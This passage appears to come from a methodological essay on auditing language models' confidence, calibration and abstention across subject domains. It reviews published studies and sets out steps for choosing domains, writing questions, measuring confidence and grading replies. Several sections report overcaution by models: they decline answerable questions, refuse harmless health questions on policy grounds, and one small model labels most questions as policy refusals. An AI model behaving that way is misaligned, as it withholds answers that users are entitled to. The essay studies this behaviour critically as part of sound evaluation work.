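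The narrow interval for science is weak evidence that the AUROC estimate is precise, because it comes from resampling only seven wrong answers. It is what you'd expect if the model gave all seven its top confidence, along with about 97% of its right answers. Resampling doesn't account for mistakes unlike those seven. One more wrong answer, given with very low confidence, would raise the AUROC to about 0.55, and two would raise it to about 0.60. The model's spread across subjects, the widest among 33 models, is also probably partly due to chance.

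Even at face value, 0.485 wouldn't mean that Gemini 2.5 Pro over-claims in science. It got 164 of 171 science questions right, or 96%, so its signed error there can't exceed +4 points. On applied questions it got 148 of 165 right, or 90%, so it could over-claim by as much as 10 points, even though its confidence discriminates best there. If the science result held up on more questions, the model's confidence couldn't help anyone find the 4% of answers that are wrong, which is a problem for abstention but a separate one from over-claiming.

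The evidence for these groups is also weak. If "applied" were a real category, a model with informative confidence in one applied subject should tend to have it in the others. Cacioli found the same average correlation, 0.173, between subjects in the same group and between subjects in different groups. He also ranked the 47 subjects with enough errors to measure. Applied subjects had an average rank of 19.6, natural sciences 21.1 and formal subjects 28.8. In this ranking, the sciences did almost as well as the applied subjects, and the applied group's lead over the formal and science subjects combined was small enough to be due to chance.

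GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu, was unusual in having a much higher AUROC in the humanities (0.818) than on applied questions (0.602). A second run on the same 598 questions three months later gave similar figures of 0.792 and 0.639, but the humanities scores rest on only three errors in the first run and two in the second. Repeating the questions shows mainly that the model's answers are repeatable, and only new questions could show whether its self-knowledge is better in the humanities. Cacioli advises against relying on a model's profile in the Atlas and recommends measuring discrimination on the content that a system will handle.

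### Trivia and medicine

The study that Liu and colleagues cite also found a weakness in science, using a different kind of confidence. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They answered 5,000 questions from TriviaQA, a trivia collection, and 3,000 from a second set called Natural Questions. Cacioli didn't ask for a confidence figure. He used the probability that the model assigned to its own answer, averaged over the answer's tokens (words or pieces of words):

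$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p(t_i \mid t_{<i})$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens and $p(t_i \mid t_{<i})$ is the probability of each token given the ones before it.

The analysis draws on signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well an observer can tell two things apart from how readily the observer says "yes". Cacioli's main measure is the share of the uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes:

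$$\frac{I(\text{correct};\,\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

The denominator is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right before anyone looks at the confidence, and the numerator is how much looking reduces it. A score of 0 means that confidence is useless for this purpose, and a score of 1 means that it settles the matter. On this data the measure ranks the four models in the same order as AUROC. These are the scores by subject on TriviaQA:

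| Subject | Llama-3 Instruct | Mistral | Llama-3 Base | Gemma-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pop culture and entertainment | 0.345 | 0.303 | 0.331 | 0.275 |
| Sports | 0.350 | 0.213 | 0.269 | 0.127 |
| Arts and literature | 0.314 | 0.213 | 0.324 | 0.191 |
| History and politics | 0.244 | 0.192 | 0.297 | 0.143 |
| Geography | 0.241 | 0.184 | 0.284 | 0.084 |
| Science and technology | 0.140 | 0.148 | 0.256 | 0.079 |

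Science and technology came last for all four models, but by a wide margin only for Llama-3 Instruct. Gemma-2 did almost as badly on geography. The agreement among the models is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because all four answered the same 634 science questions, and any oddity in those questions would affect every model.

The two Llama columns show a base model and Instruct, the version its developer trained further to follow instructions. The two models' confidence is similarly informative in arts and literature, but in science Instruct's is only slightly more than half as informative as the base model's. One pair of models isn't enough to establish that the extra training caused this difference.

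These scores affect how much abstention helps. When Cacioli kept only the most confident half of the answers, Llama-3 Base's accuracy rose from 47.8% to 74.0%. Gemma-2, whose confidence was the least informative overall, gained less, rising from 62.7% to 80.1%, but remained more accurate. Abstention should likewise help less in subjects where confidence is uninformative, though the study reports the gains only for all subjects together.

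Medicine sits inside the Atlas's applied group, where discrimination was best, but it is far from uniform. Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested ten open models and three from OpenAI on 1,810 questions from 11 clinical specialties. Their preferred measure of confidence, called semantic entropy, comes from asking the same question ten times. The more the answers scatter across the options, the lower the confidence. Here are some of the results for OpenAI's GPT-4.1:

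| Specialty | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical psychology | 93.9% | 0.955 |
| Cardiology | 89.5% | 0.900 |
| Gastroenterology | 90.1% | 0.747 |
| Clinical laboratory science | 93.2% | 0.707 |
| Speech-language pathology | 31.2% | 0.498 |

Clinical psychology and laboratory science have nearly the same accuracy, but their AUROCs differ by 0.25. As in the Atlas, some of that difference may be chance, because psychology's AUROC of 0.955 comes from only 106 questions and depends on the equivalent of six or seven wrong answers. The best model also changes with the specialty. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC was higher than GPT-4.1's in laboratory science, at 0.815, and much lower in gastroenterology, at 0.606.

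The result for speech-language pathology looks suspicious. All 13 models got between 27% and 35% of the questions right, where guessing would get 25%. GPT-4.1 beat Llama-3.2-3B, a tiny model, by less than 3 points, compared with 41 points in cardiology. The questions may be extremely hard, but a faulty answer key would produce much the same pattern, including the AUROC of 0.5. An auditor who finds a subject like this should check the answer key before concluding anything about self-knowledge.

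Testoni and Calixto also sorted the questions by type, such as diagnosis, treatment and definition. Discrimination was weaker on the types models found harder, and procedures and operations were the hardest overall. A specialty could therefore score badly because its exam asks more about procedures.

The method used to measure confidence mattered as much as the specialty. For DeepSeek-R1-70B, a reasoning model, AUROC was 0.661 with average token probability and 0.837 with semantic entropy. Comparing two subjects is meaningful only if confidence is measured the same way in both. Llama-3.2-3B had the best overall AUROC with semantic entropy but was among the worst-calibrated models.

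### Two false findings from processing the answers

In version 2 of the Atlas, Cacioli withdrew version 1's finding that GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had the most variable confidence of all the models and almost no ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones (AUROC 0.530). The parser, the script that extracts answers and numbers from replies, had found no confidence figure in 980 of the model's 1,500 replies and had filled in 50 each time. On the 518 usable replies, the AUROC was 0.800. Cacioli also withdrew his inference that training matters more than size, which he had drawn because the smaller GPT-oss-20B had appeared to do better.

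It's easy to reconstruct how the filled-in values produced the result. The model was about 90% accurate whether or not it stated a confidence, so the parser inserted 50 about equally often for right and wrong answers. If you pick a right and a wrong answer at random, both have genuine confidence figures only about 12% of the time. When both have a 50, they tie, which counts as half. When only one does, the other is usually higher, and it is as likely to belong to the wrong answer as to the right one. The expected AUROC is therefore roughly

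$$0.12 \times 0.80 + 0.88 \times 0.50 \approx 0.54,$$

which is very close to the false result.

The share of replies with a missing confidence figure also varied by subject, from 59% in natural science to 74% in factual recall, so a default value can create differences between subjects as well as between models. Cacioli could detect the default of 50 because no reply from GPT-oss-120B contained a confidence of 50, and he could find the mistake only because he had kept the raw replies. He recommends that researchers report how often the parser used a default for each model and exclude those values before any analysis.

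The trivia study's automatic grader had a similar problem. It compared each answer with a list of accepted ones and often rejected full sentences that contained the right answer. A comparison with 1,200 human judgements showed that it had missed 53% of one model's correct answers but only 26% of another's, because some models give wordier answers. Correcting the grader raised Mistral's measured accuracy from 42.7% to 56.0%. It also lowered the measured information in Mistral's confidence from 0.328, the highest of the four models, to 0.206, the third highest.

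Before the correction, the four models ranked in exactly opposite order on accuracy and self-knowledge, which suggested that more capable models have less self-knowledge. After it, the rank correlation was −0.80 on TriviaQA, from only four models, and zero on Natural Questions. Cacioli no longer claims that self-knowledge falls as accuracy rises. He also warns that 18.4% of the answers the new grader still rejects are correct. If a subject tends to draw longer answers, a grader like this will misjudge that subject more often, which could look like a difference in self-knowledge.

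### Better monitoring or fewer errors

A model's AUROC can rise when it answers more questions correctly, even if its confidence on every question stays the same and it is no better at detecting its mistakes. Suppose that a model gives 95% confidence to all its right answers. It also has 25 wrong answers, 20 at 95% confidence and 5 at 60%. The 20 tie with the right answers and the 5 fall below them, so the AUROC is (20 × 0.5 + 5)/25 = 0.60. Now suppose that a new version answers 18 of those 20 questions correctly, still at 95% confidence. That leaves 2 wrong answers at 95% and 5 at 60%, so the AUROC rises to (2 × 0.5 + 5)/7 = 0.86.

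To separate these two causes, Cacioli took the questions that an older model had answered wrongly with at least 70% confidence and looked at what its successor did with them:

| Older and newer model | Confident errors by the older model | Share the newer model got right | Change in confidence where the newer model was still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B | 321 | 82.6% | −2.7 points |
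| Claude Opus 4.1, Opus 4.5 | 80 | 35.0% | −7.9 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1, Opus 4.7 | 80 | 45.0% | −6.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.7 | 66 | 37.9% | +0.2 points |

Google's Gemma had the largest improvement in AUROC, from 0.565 for Gemma 3 to 0.771 for Gemma 4, mainly because Gemma 4 made fewer errors. But Gemma 4 also got 32 questions wrong that Gemma 3 had got right, and its mean confidence on them was 90.8%.

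AUROC rose from 0.708 for Opus 4.1 to 0.798 for Opus 4.5. Cacioli interprets this as better monitoring, because the newer model was less confident in the errors that remained. That is reasonable, but confidence fell by almost the same amount, from 85.7% to 77.9%, on the questions that Opus 4.1 got wrong and Opus 4.5 got right. Opus 4.5 seems to have become less confident on the kind of question that Opus 4.1 got wrong, without becoming much better at distinguishing its right answers to those questions from its wrong ones.

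A model's AUROC might be higher in law than in chemistry because the model is better at noticing its legal mistakes, or because fewer of the law questions lead it to confident wrong answers. Cacioli could separate these two causes when comparing model generations because both models had answered the same questions. An auditor can't use this method to compare subjects, because they have no questions in common.

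### Asking for a yes or no instead of a number

A model can also express doubt by taking back an answer. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, gave 20 models 524 items and, after most answers, asked them to KEEP or WITHDRAW the answer and then to bet on it or decline to bet. His main measure is the *withdraw delta*:

$$\Delta = P(\text{withdraw} \mid \text{wrong}) - P(\text{withdraw} \mid \text{right})$$

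A model that withdraws 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones has a delta of +50 points. A model that keeps all of its answers, or withdraws all of them, has a delta of zero.

Cacioli sorted 20 models into three profiles: those that kept nearly every answer, those that withdrew nearly every answer, and those that withdrew selectively. Twelve models changed profile across the battery's six domains. These domains are kinds of mental task, such as learning invented words or comparing sizes, so the results are not evidence about subjects like law or biology. The classification is also fragile, because moving the cut-offs by 5 points changes the profile of 9 or 10 models.

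Claude Sonnet 4.6's delta varied the most, from +8.3 points on the word-learning task to +93.0 on the task about sizes. But Sonnet got 97.7% of the 88 size items right, so it had only two wrong answers to withdraw. Withdrawing both, along with 6 of the 86 right answers, gives a delta of 93.0. If Sonnet had kept one of the two wrong answers, the delta would have been 43.

All 20 models also appear in the Atlas, so Cacioli could compare the two methods. The rank correlation between a model's discrimination in the battery and in the Atlas was zero. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95% of its correct answers in the battery, which is extreme under-claiming, yet its stated confidence on MMLU discriminated well, with an AUROC of 0.769. Gemma 3 12B withdrew answers selectively in the battery, with an average delta of +21 points, but its AUROC on MMLU was 0.505, close to chance. The two tests use different questions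 and also ask about confidence in different ways, so it's unclear from this comparison which difference is responsible. Asking a model about its confidence in both ways after the same answers would settle this.

The battery paper describes the rankings by accuracy and by self-monitoring as largely inverted, and it cites the trivia study's inverted ranking as independent support. That support disappeared when Cacioli corrected the trivia grader. The battery's own data don't show an inversion either, since the correlation between accuracy and the average withdraw delta is only 0.16.

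### AA-Omniscience and the mixing of knowledge with restraint

The tests above required an answer to every question, except for one task in the battery that let models decline before answering. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test built for the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, lets a model decline any question. The original version has 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out the easy ones. Another model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

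If c, p, i and a are the numbers of replies in those four classes, the two main scores are

$$\text{index} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}.$$

The index takes away a point for a wrong answer and gives nothing for an abstention, so a model should answer whenever it has at least an even chance of being right. The hallucination rate covers only the questions that the model didn't get right, and is the share of those where it gave a wrong answer. With A for accuracy over all questions and H for the hallucination rate, the two scores are linked:

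$$\text{index} = 100\,[A - H(1-A)].$$

A model can therefore reach the same index by knowing a lot and guessing freely, or by knowing less and abstaining more often. When the benchmark came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) noted that Anthropic led because of its low hallucination rate, while OpenAI and xAI ranked where they did mainly because of accuracy. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index, at only 4.8. It answered 36% of the questions correctly, which implies a hallucination rate of about 49%. GPT-5 answered 39% correctly, but its hallucination rate of 81% puts its index at about −10.

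Scores have risen greatly since then. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which drops questions that had become too easy, so its scores aren't comparable with the old ones. At the start of November, Gemini 4 Carbon led with an index of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but its index implies that it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon's index and its hallucination rate of 11% imply an accuracy of about 59%, with only 4% or 5% of all questions answered wrongly.

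Gemini 4 Carbon leads because it abstains more often, and whether that makes it the better model depends on how heavily wrong answers should be penalised. With no penalty, Fable 5.1 would be ahead by about 9 points. With a penalty of half a point, which Jackson and colleagues suggest for a future version, the two would be about level, provided that neither model changed its behaviour. Artificial Analysis's overall ranking of models now counts Omniscience accuracy and the non-hallucination rate separately, with weights of 10% and 5%, according to Raschka, who tracks the ranking's composition.

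The best model also varied by domain in the November 2025 results. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. Newer models have since overtaken all three. Artificial Analysis now presents its domain scores as a colour chart, with a separate scale for each domain from green for the best model to red for the worst. Readers can use the chart to choose a model for legal work, but not to tell whether that model is more reliable in law than in health.

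A domain index wouldn't reveal the direction of a model's error even with exact figures. A low score in health might mean that the model guesses too much, declines questions it could have answered, or knows little about health. The hallucination rate helps to detect guessing but not under-claiming, because nobody asks the model for its best guess on the questions it declines. A model that declined everything would have a hallucination rate of zero and an index of zero, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models in November 2025. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results from September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, though it is a very small model and ranked far from the top for knowledge.

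The grader's instructions also count both refusals and abstentions, where the model says that it doesn't know, as "not attempted". A model that refuses harmless health questions on policy grounds will therefore have a lower hallucination rate in health, as if it were more aware of its own ignorance. A reply that admits ignorance and then offers two possible names also counts as not attempted, even if one of the names is right.

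Each question's prompt includes its domain and topic, along with a statement that admitting ignorance is better than answering incorrectly. Few users write prompts like this. The domain and topic labels might make a model more cautious in subjects such as law or medicine, and the benchmark would then overstate how cautious it is with ordinary users. An auditor could test this by running the same questions with and without the labels. The public part of the original benchmark contains only 600 questions, about 14 per topic, and Jackson and colleagues warn that this is too few for reliable results by domain.

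## Choosing domains, writing questions and collecting the model's answers

The first half of an audit has five steps: choosing the domains, writing the questions, measuring confidence, asking each question with and without the option to abstain, and grading the replies.

### Choosing the domains

An auditor can divide questions by how people will use the model, by academic subject, or by groups found in the data.

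Dividing domains by use gives the most relevant results for whoever deploys the model. A law firm that uses a model to check contracts and to summarise case law has two domains, even though a university would file both under law. But someone has to write and check the questions, and there are usually no published results to compare with.

Academic subjects take less work to use as domains because many question sets already have subject labels, but some labels are too coarse. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) takes its domains from such labels. One of its question sets, ARC, had no subject labels, so the paper treats all of it as a single science domain, in which opposite calibration errors in physics and biology could cancel out. The method also allows any domain with at least 30 questions. At 90% accuracy, a domain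 of 30 questions has only three wrong answers, too few to measure discrimination.

Clustering can group questions without using subject labels. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) converts each question and its answer options into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and then looks for clusters. This gives 39 groups for MMLU's 57 subjects, and 37.7% of questions belong to more than one group. The groups match the subject labels only partly, scoring 0.614 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is a perfect match. The method forms the groups from question text alone, on a separate sample, and then keeps them fixed. An auditor should do the same, because groups tuned on the answers under test can merely separate the model's lucky guesses from its unlucky ones.

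It's also possible to search for the errors directly. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, train a map that places questions with similar calibration errors near one another. They then estimate the signed error around a question x as a weighted average over its neighbours:

$$\hat e(x) = \frac{\sum_i w_i(x)\,(\text{confidence}_i - \text{correct}_i)}{\sum_i w_i(x)}$$

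Here *correct* is 1 or 0, and the weight $w_i$ shrinks with distance on the map. (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use the opposite sign.) In a test on artificial data with three clusters, two of which had opposite errors, the pooled calibration plot looked nearly perfect, but the estimates correlated at 0.95 with the true errors. The main danger is that the map can isolate each question, so that the average is just one result. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore penalise small neighbourhoods during training.

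The regions that data-driven methods find have no names, so an auditor can't easily tell users which questions to be careful with. I would choose domains by what people use the model for, and use data-driven methods only to check for miscalibration that those domains don't reveal.

The clearest sign of a bad grouping is that opposite errors cancel inside a domain. Another is that the subjects in a group resemble one another no more than they resemble those in other groups, as Cacioli found for the six groups in his Atlas.

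Grouping questions by the model's own score is also bad. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* sorts questions into easy, medium and hard by the probability the model assigns to its answer, then sets thresholds on that same score. The paper points out that its "hard" group contains low-confidence answers by construction. Difficulty should be measured independently of the model's score, such as by human success rates or the accuracy of other models.

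Finally, each domain should include more than one task. *Beyond Confidence* has two to five tasks in each of its eight domains, with about 400 questions per domain at each of two difficulty levels. That is a good size to copy, but the standard questions come from one benchmark and the hard ones from others, so the type of task changes along with the difficulty. One of the eight domains is "known failures", and an auditor can't learn much about any subject from over-claiming there.

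### Writing the questions

Each domain needs questions that have an answer and questions that don't. Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Know2Guess*, built a set of 1,200 questions on commonsense, trivia, medicine, science and problems that combine several facts. Of these, 960 are answerable and 240 are not, with 48 unanswerable ones in each domain. They tested nine open models on 1,080 of the questions, and five of the results show why both kinds are necessary:

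| Model | Right, answerable questions | Abstained, answerable | Abstained, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48% | 6% | 92% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 44% | 4% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41% | 0.1% | 11% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34% | 36% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8% | 12% | 46% |

Qwen3-8B abstained on every unanswerable question, but it also abstained on 36% of the questions it should have answered, about six times the rate of Qwen3.5-9B.

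Qwen2.5-1.5B shows why an auditor must count refusals separately. The prompt asked each model to label its decision as an answer, an abstention or a policy refusal, and this model's replies counted as policy refusals on 67% of all questions, though no obvious policy would forbid questions about gills and arteries. With a different prompt layout, the same model abstained on 69% of the answerable questions and 94% of the unanswerable ones, so at most 26% of its replies overall could have been refusals. The model's choice of label probably depended little on what the labels mean.

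Meng and colleagues count every abstention on an answerable question as unnecessary, whether or not the model knew the answer, so the 36% figure for Qwen3-8B doesn't yet measure under-claiming. Qwen3-8B was right on only 54% of the questions it attempted, so it would probably have been wrong on many of the 312 it declined. We can't tell how many from the benchmark, because it didn't require the model to answer them.

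Unanswerable questions should also come in several kinds. *Know2Guess* includes questions about invented names, questions that combine real-sounding things in unsupported ways, and questions that leave out necessary information. Llama-3-8B abstained on 40% of those with missing information, 4% of those with invented names and none of the unsupported combinations. If one domain had more questions with missing information than another, Llama would look more cautious there even if the subject made no difference.

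Answerable and unanswerable questions must look alike, or the model can recognise the unanswerable ones by their style. Meng and colleagues trained a simple text classifier, with no factual knowledge, on 120 of their questions. It picked out the unanswerable ones among the rest with an AUROC of 0.98, using words such as "observatory" and "festival". High abstention on these questions is therefore weak evidence that a model can recognise the limits of its knowledge. An auditor can run the same classifier on a draft question set and rewrite the questions until the AUROC is closer to 0.5.

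*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) describes a good way to write plausible unanswerable questions for each domain. Jung and Gonen take real medical, legal and scientific terms and replace some of the words with other words or with blends of two words. For example, "nuclear chemistry" becomes "entermolecule chemistry". They search a text collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens and discard any term that appears in it. Two human raters found the invented terms about as plausible and specific as rare real ones. Invented names of events and organisations were less specific than real names, so they need more manual editing.

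The wording of the question also affects how often models treat an invented term as real. Jung and Gonen's six main models wrongly treated an invented concept as real 16% of the time when asked whether it existed, but 33% when asked what it meant. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, at its low reasoning setting, went from 4% to 55% on invented terms. Users rarely ask whether a term exists before asking about it, so most of the unanswerable questions should be worded as if the term exists.

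Questions about rare real concepts make the best answerable half. Across models and question types, abstention on invented concepts correlated at 0.76 with abstention on rare real concepts, but only at 0.32 with abstention on common ones. If the answerable questions are all about common concepts, a model can tell them from the questions about invented concepts by familiarity alone. Rare concepts aren't always easy to find. Jung and Gonen counted a concept as rare if it appeared at most 15 times in the text collection, and none of their legal terms qualified.

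The question format should stay the same across domains. Each *Know2Guess* domain draws its answerable questions from a different public dataset, so the difference between Qwen3.5-9B's scores in medicine (0.25) and commonsense (0.72) may partly reflect the datasets. Each domain should also have questions at two or more levels of difficulty, because the regression that separates the effect of difficulty from that of subject depends on them.

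The auditor should also test the exact model and tools that people will use. Jung and Gonen note that web search often helps a model abstain on invented concepts, because the search finds nothing. Specialist training can make a model more or less likely to accept invented terms. MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma 3 4B, treated 47% of invented medical terms as real, compared with 90% for the general model. SaulLM, a legal version of Mistral 7B, treated 90% of invented legal terms as real, compared with 64% for its general counterpart.

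### Measuring confidence

There are five common ways to measure a model's confidence, and they differ in cost:

| Method | What the auditor does | Extra cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Asks for a number with the answer or just after it | None, or one short call |
| Token probabilities | Reads the probability the model gave to its answer | None, but some closed models don't provide it |
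| Repeated sampling | Asks the question several times and measures agreement | One full answer per sample |
| P(True) | Shows the model its answer and asks whether it is true | One or two short calls |
| Asking beforehand | Asks whether the model knows the answer before it gives one | One or two short calls |

Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, compared three of these on the same 99 trivia questions:

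| Method | DeepSeek Flash AUROC | DeepSeek Flash ECE | Claude Sonnet 5 AUROC | Claude Sonnet 5 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.029 | 0.937 | 0.048 |
| P(True), as a stated number | 0.920 | 0.133 | 0.959 | 0.075 |
| Agreement with three more samples | 0.765 | 0.064 | 0.790 | 0.144 |

Each model made fewer than ten errors, so the order of the first two methods could be due to chance. The difference in DeepSeek's calibration is more informative. Its P(True) averaged 78% when 91% of its answers were correct, which is 13 points too low, while the confidence it stated with those answers was nearly calibrated.

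*Stated confidence* is the easiest to collect, but it depends on the wording of the request. When Meyer and colleagues reworded the request without changing its meaning, 4% to 9% of the scores for the same answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. Some models also state nearly the same high number every time.

*Token probabilities* avoid that problem but can be extremely overconfident. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) corrects them with temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. A constant of 1 changes nothing, and a larger one pulls the probabilities closer together. The constant was 4.1 for GPT-4o and 29.3 for DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model. Despite this overconfidence, token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated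 confidence did in all four models tested. An auditor should calculate the signed error before any temperature scaling, because scaling removes much of the miscalibration the audit is meant to measure.

*Repeated sampling* fails when a model has learned something false. In Meyer and colleagues' test, all three extra samples agreed with the original answer in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. Three samples also allow only four possible scores. More samples can work better, as Testoni and Calixto found with ten on medical questions, but each one requires another run of the model.

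*P(True)* usually comes from the probabilities of two option letters, and models can favour a letter because of its position. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, asks with the options in both orders and averages the results. The raw score still isn't a probability that the answer is right. When Moon used it directly with a threshold of 0.75, the models did worse than if they had declined every question.

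When a model is asked for its confidence after an answer, with P(True) or any other method, the result also depends on whose answer it appears to be. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tested this in six open models by placing the same answer in either the model's turn or the user's. Average confidence was higher in the model's own turn by 16 points with P(True), 18 with a stated percentage and 27 with verbal ratings from "very low" to "very high". The paper suggests presenting the model's answer as the user's, which lowered ECE by 10 to 26 points on average, depending on the method.

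I doubt the improvement would be as large in an audit. The test covered all four options of each question, so three-quarters of the answers were wrong, and almost anything that lowered confidence would have improved calibration. The same change could cause under-claiming in a model that is right 80% of the time.

*Asking beforehand* can avoid generating an answer the system won't use, but the model has to judge the question without seeing its answer. The results can differ greatly from those after answering, as Kale found for GPT-5.4 on logic puzzles. *Beyond Confidence* tried other self-ratings, such as the effort a task takes and the model's ability to do it. On the standard tasks, the best rating for each model beat confidence by 8 to 10 points of AUROC on average. Some of that gain comes from picking the best of seven ratings after seeing the results, though effort and ability were fairly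 consistently the best. These ratings run from 1 to 10 and aren't probabilities, so calculating a signed error from them takes a further step.

The main method should be the one the deployed system will use. Applying a second method to the same answers shows how much the result depends on the choice of method. The dependence can be strong. The Atlas found no correlation between models' discrimination under one format and their discrimination under another.

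### Asking every question twice

To score the questions that a model declines, the auditor asks everything twice, in separate conversations. In one pass the model may abstain, and in the other it must give its best guess. Each question then falls into one of four groups:

| | Right when required to answer | Wrong when required to answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Answered when free to abstain** | Useful answer | Possible over-claiming |
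| **Declined when free to abstain** | Possible under-claiming | Useful abstention |

The table uses the word "possible" because one question isn't enough evidence. To decide, the auditor has to compare the break-even probability with the share of declined questions that the model would have answered correctly.

Kumaran and colleagues used this design on 1,000 factual questions with four options each. GPT-4o got 63.7% right when it had to answer. When it could abstain, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and declined 56.6%. If its accuracy on the questions it answered in both passes was about the same each time, it would have been right on roughly 60% of those it declined ((63.7 − 30.0)/56.6), not far below its 69% accuracy on those it answered. DeepSeek declined 82.0% of the questions, and by the same calculation would have got about 66% of them right. With a break-even probability of 0.5,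 both models under-claimed heavily.

The prompt contributed a lot to this. It included a false warning that some questions might have no correct option, and advice to be "safe" rather than sorry. An auditor who wants to know how a model behaves for ordinary users shouldn't use a prompt like that.

Answers can also change between passes. When abstention was available, GPT-4o's original answer remained its top choice among the four options on only 82% of the questions. Moon found that comparisons between models' decisions and their confidence depended heavily on how he handled such changes. A sensible check is to calculate the results both for all questions and for only those where the answer stayed the same.

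Some replies in the second pass will still contain no answer. The auditor needs to count these separately, because an abstention should usually turn into a guess when the model has to answer, but a policy refusal may not. For a suspected capability denial, the auditor has to give the model the task and see whether it can do it.

### How wording changes the abstention rate

The abstention rate from the first pass depends so much on the prompt that it means little without the exact wording. Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) on 500 trivia questions. The prompt used a rule from Kalai and colleagues: abstain if the probability of being right is below a threshold t, with an abstention scored as t of a correct answer. In half of the conditions, Moon added one line telling the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain". These are the average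 abstention rates:

| Prompt | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the added line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should also have increased abstention, but abstention fell by 0.8 points with the line and by 5.5 points without it.

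The abstention rates with the added line were so high that they had little room to rise. But Moon also tested eight other models, with up to 32 billion parameters, and some abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line. The abstention rate did not rise by more than 4.8 points for any of the eight.

Other wordings at the same threshold of 0.75 gave very different abstention rates. Stating the rule as point penalties led to 24% abstention, and two paraphrases led to 35% and 10%. Asking for a short reply led to 9%, while permission to say "I don't know", with no threshold, led to 55%. This suggests that the added line works mainly by offering abstention as a reply, not by restricting the format.

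The wording can reverse the conclusion of an audit. Without the added line, at a threshold of 0.75, all 12 models scored worse than they would have by declining every question, so they answered too often. With the line, at a threshold of 0.5, they answered 7% of the questions. With a calibrated cut-off applied outside the models, they would have answered 46%, and 71% of those answers would have been right, so by that standard they answered far too rarely.

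Moon also tested whether the models could apply a threshold when they didn't have to estimate their own chance of being right. He showed each model its own answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 models averaged 0.04. Some models seemed to use their own estimate of whether the answer was correct as well as the stated probability, so the test didn't fully isolate their ability to apply a threshold.

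Larger models responded to a stated threshold in Kumaran and colleagues' experiments, but only partly. The prompt told each model to rate its confidence privately and answer only if that exceeded T%, with T running from 0 to 100. Abstention rose with T in all four models. The researchers then estimated the threshold at which a model is equally likely to answer or abstain:

$$T^* = \text{shift} + \text{scale} \times \text{confidence}$$

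The full version also has a small term for difficulty. A model that follows the instruction exactly has a shift of 0 and a scale of 1. DeepSeek came close, with a shift of −8.5 and a scale of 1.05. GPT-4o had a shift of −97.6 and a scale of 1.80, so when its confidence was 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a stated threshold of only about 46%. Moon points out that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions when the threshold was 10%. It should have answered all of them, because even a random guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right.

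The choice of models and prompts also makes the response look more general than it is. The researchers left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it rarely abstained. Gemma 3 27B barely reacted to the original prompt, so they generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. Since their prompt spelled out the comparison step by step, it's unclear whether size or wording explains the difference from Moon's results.

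An auditor should use the deployed system's own prompt, keep it identical across domains, and repeat the first pass with at least two other wordings. If the model under-claims in chemistry under only one wording, the finding applies only to that wording. If the prompt states a threshold, testing a second one will show whether the model responds to the threshold at all.

### Grading the replies

The last step is to code what each reply does and, if it contains an answer, whether the answer is right. These rules cover most cases:

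| Reply | Code |
|---|---|
| Gives an answer, perhaps with a mild caveat | Answer, right or wrong |
| "I'm not sure, but it may be Lyon" | Hedged answer, right or wrong |
| "I don't know" | Abstention |
| Asks for context or points out a false premise | Abstention, with the reason |
| Declines on policy or safety grounds | Refusal |
| "I'm not able to do that" | Claimed inability, to check against a real attempt |
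| Nothing readable | Unreadable |

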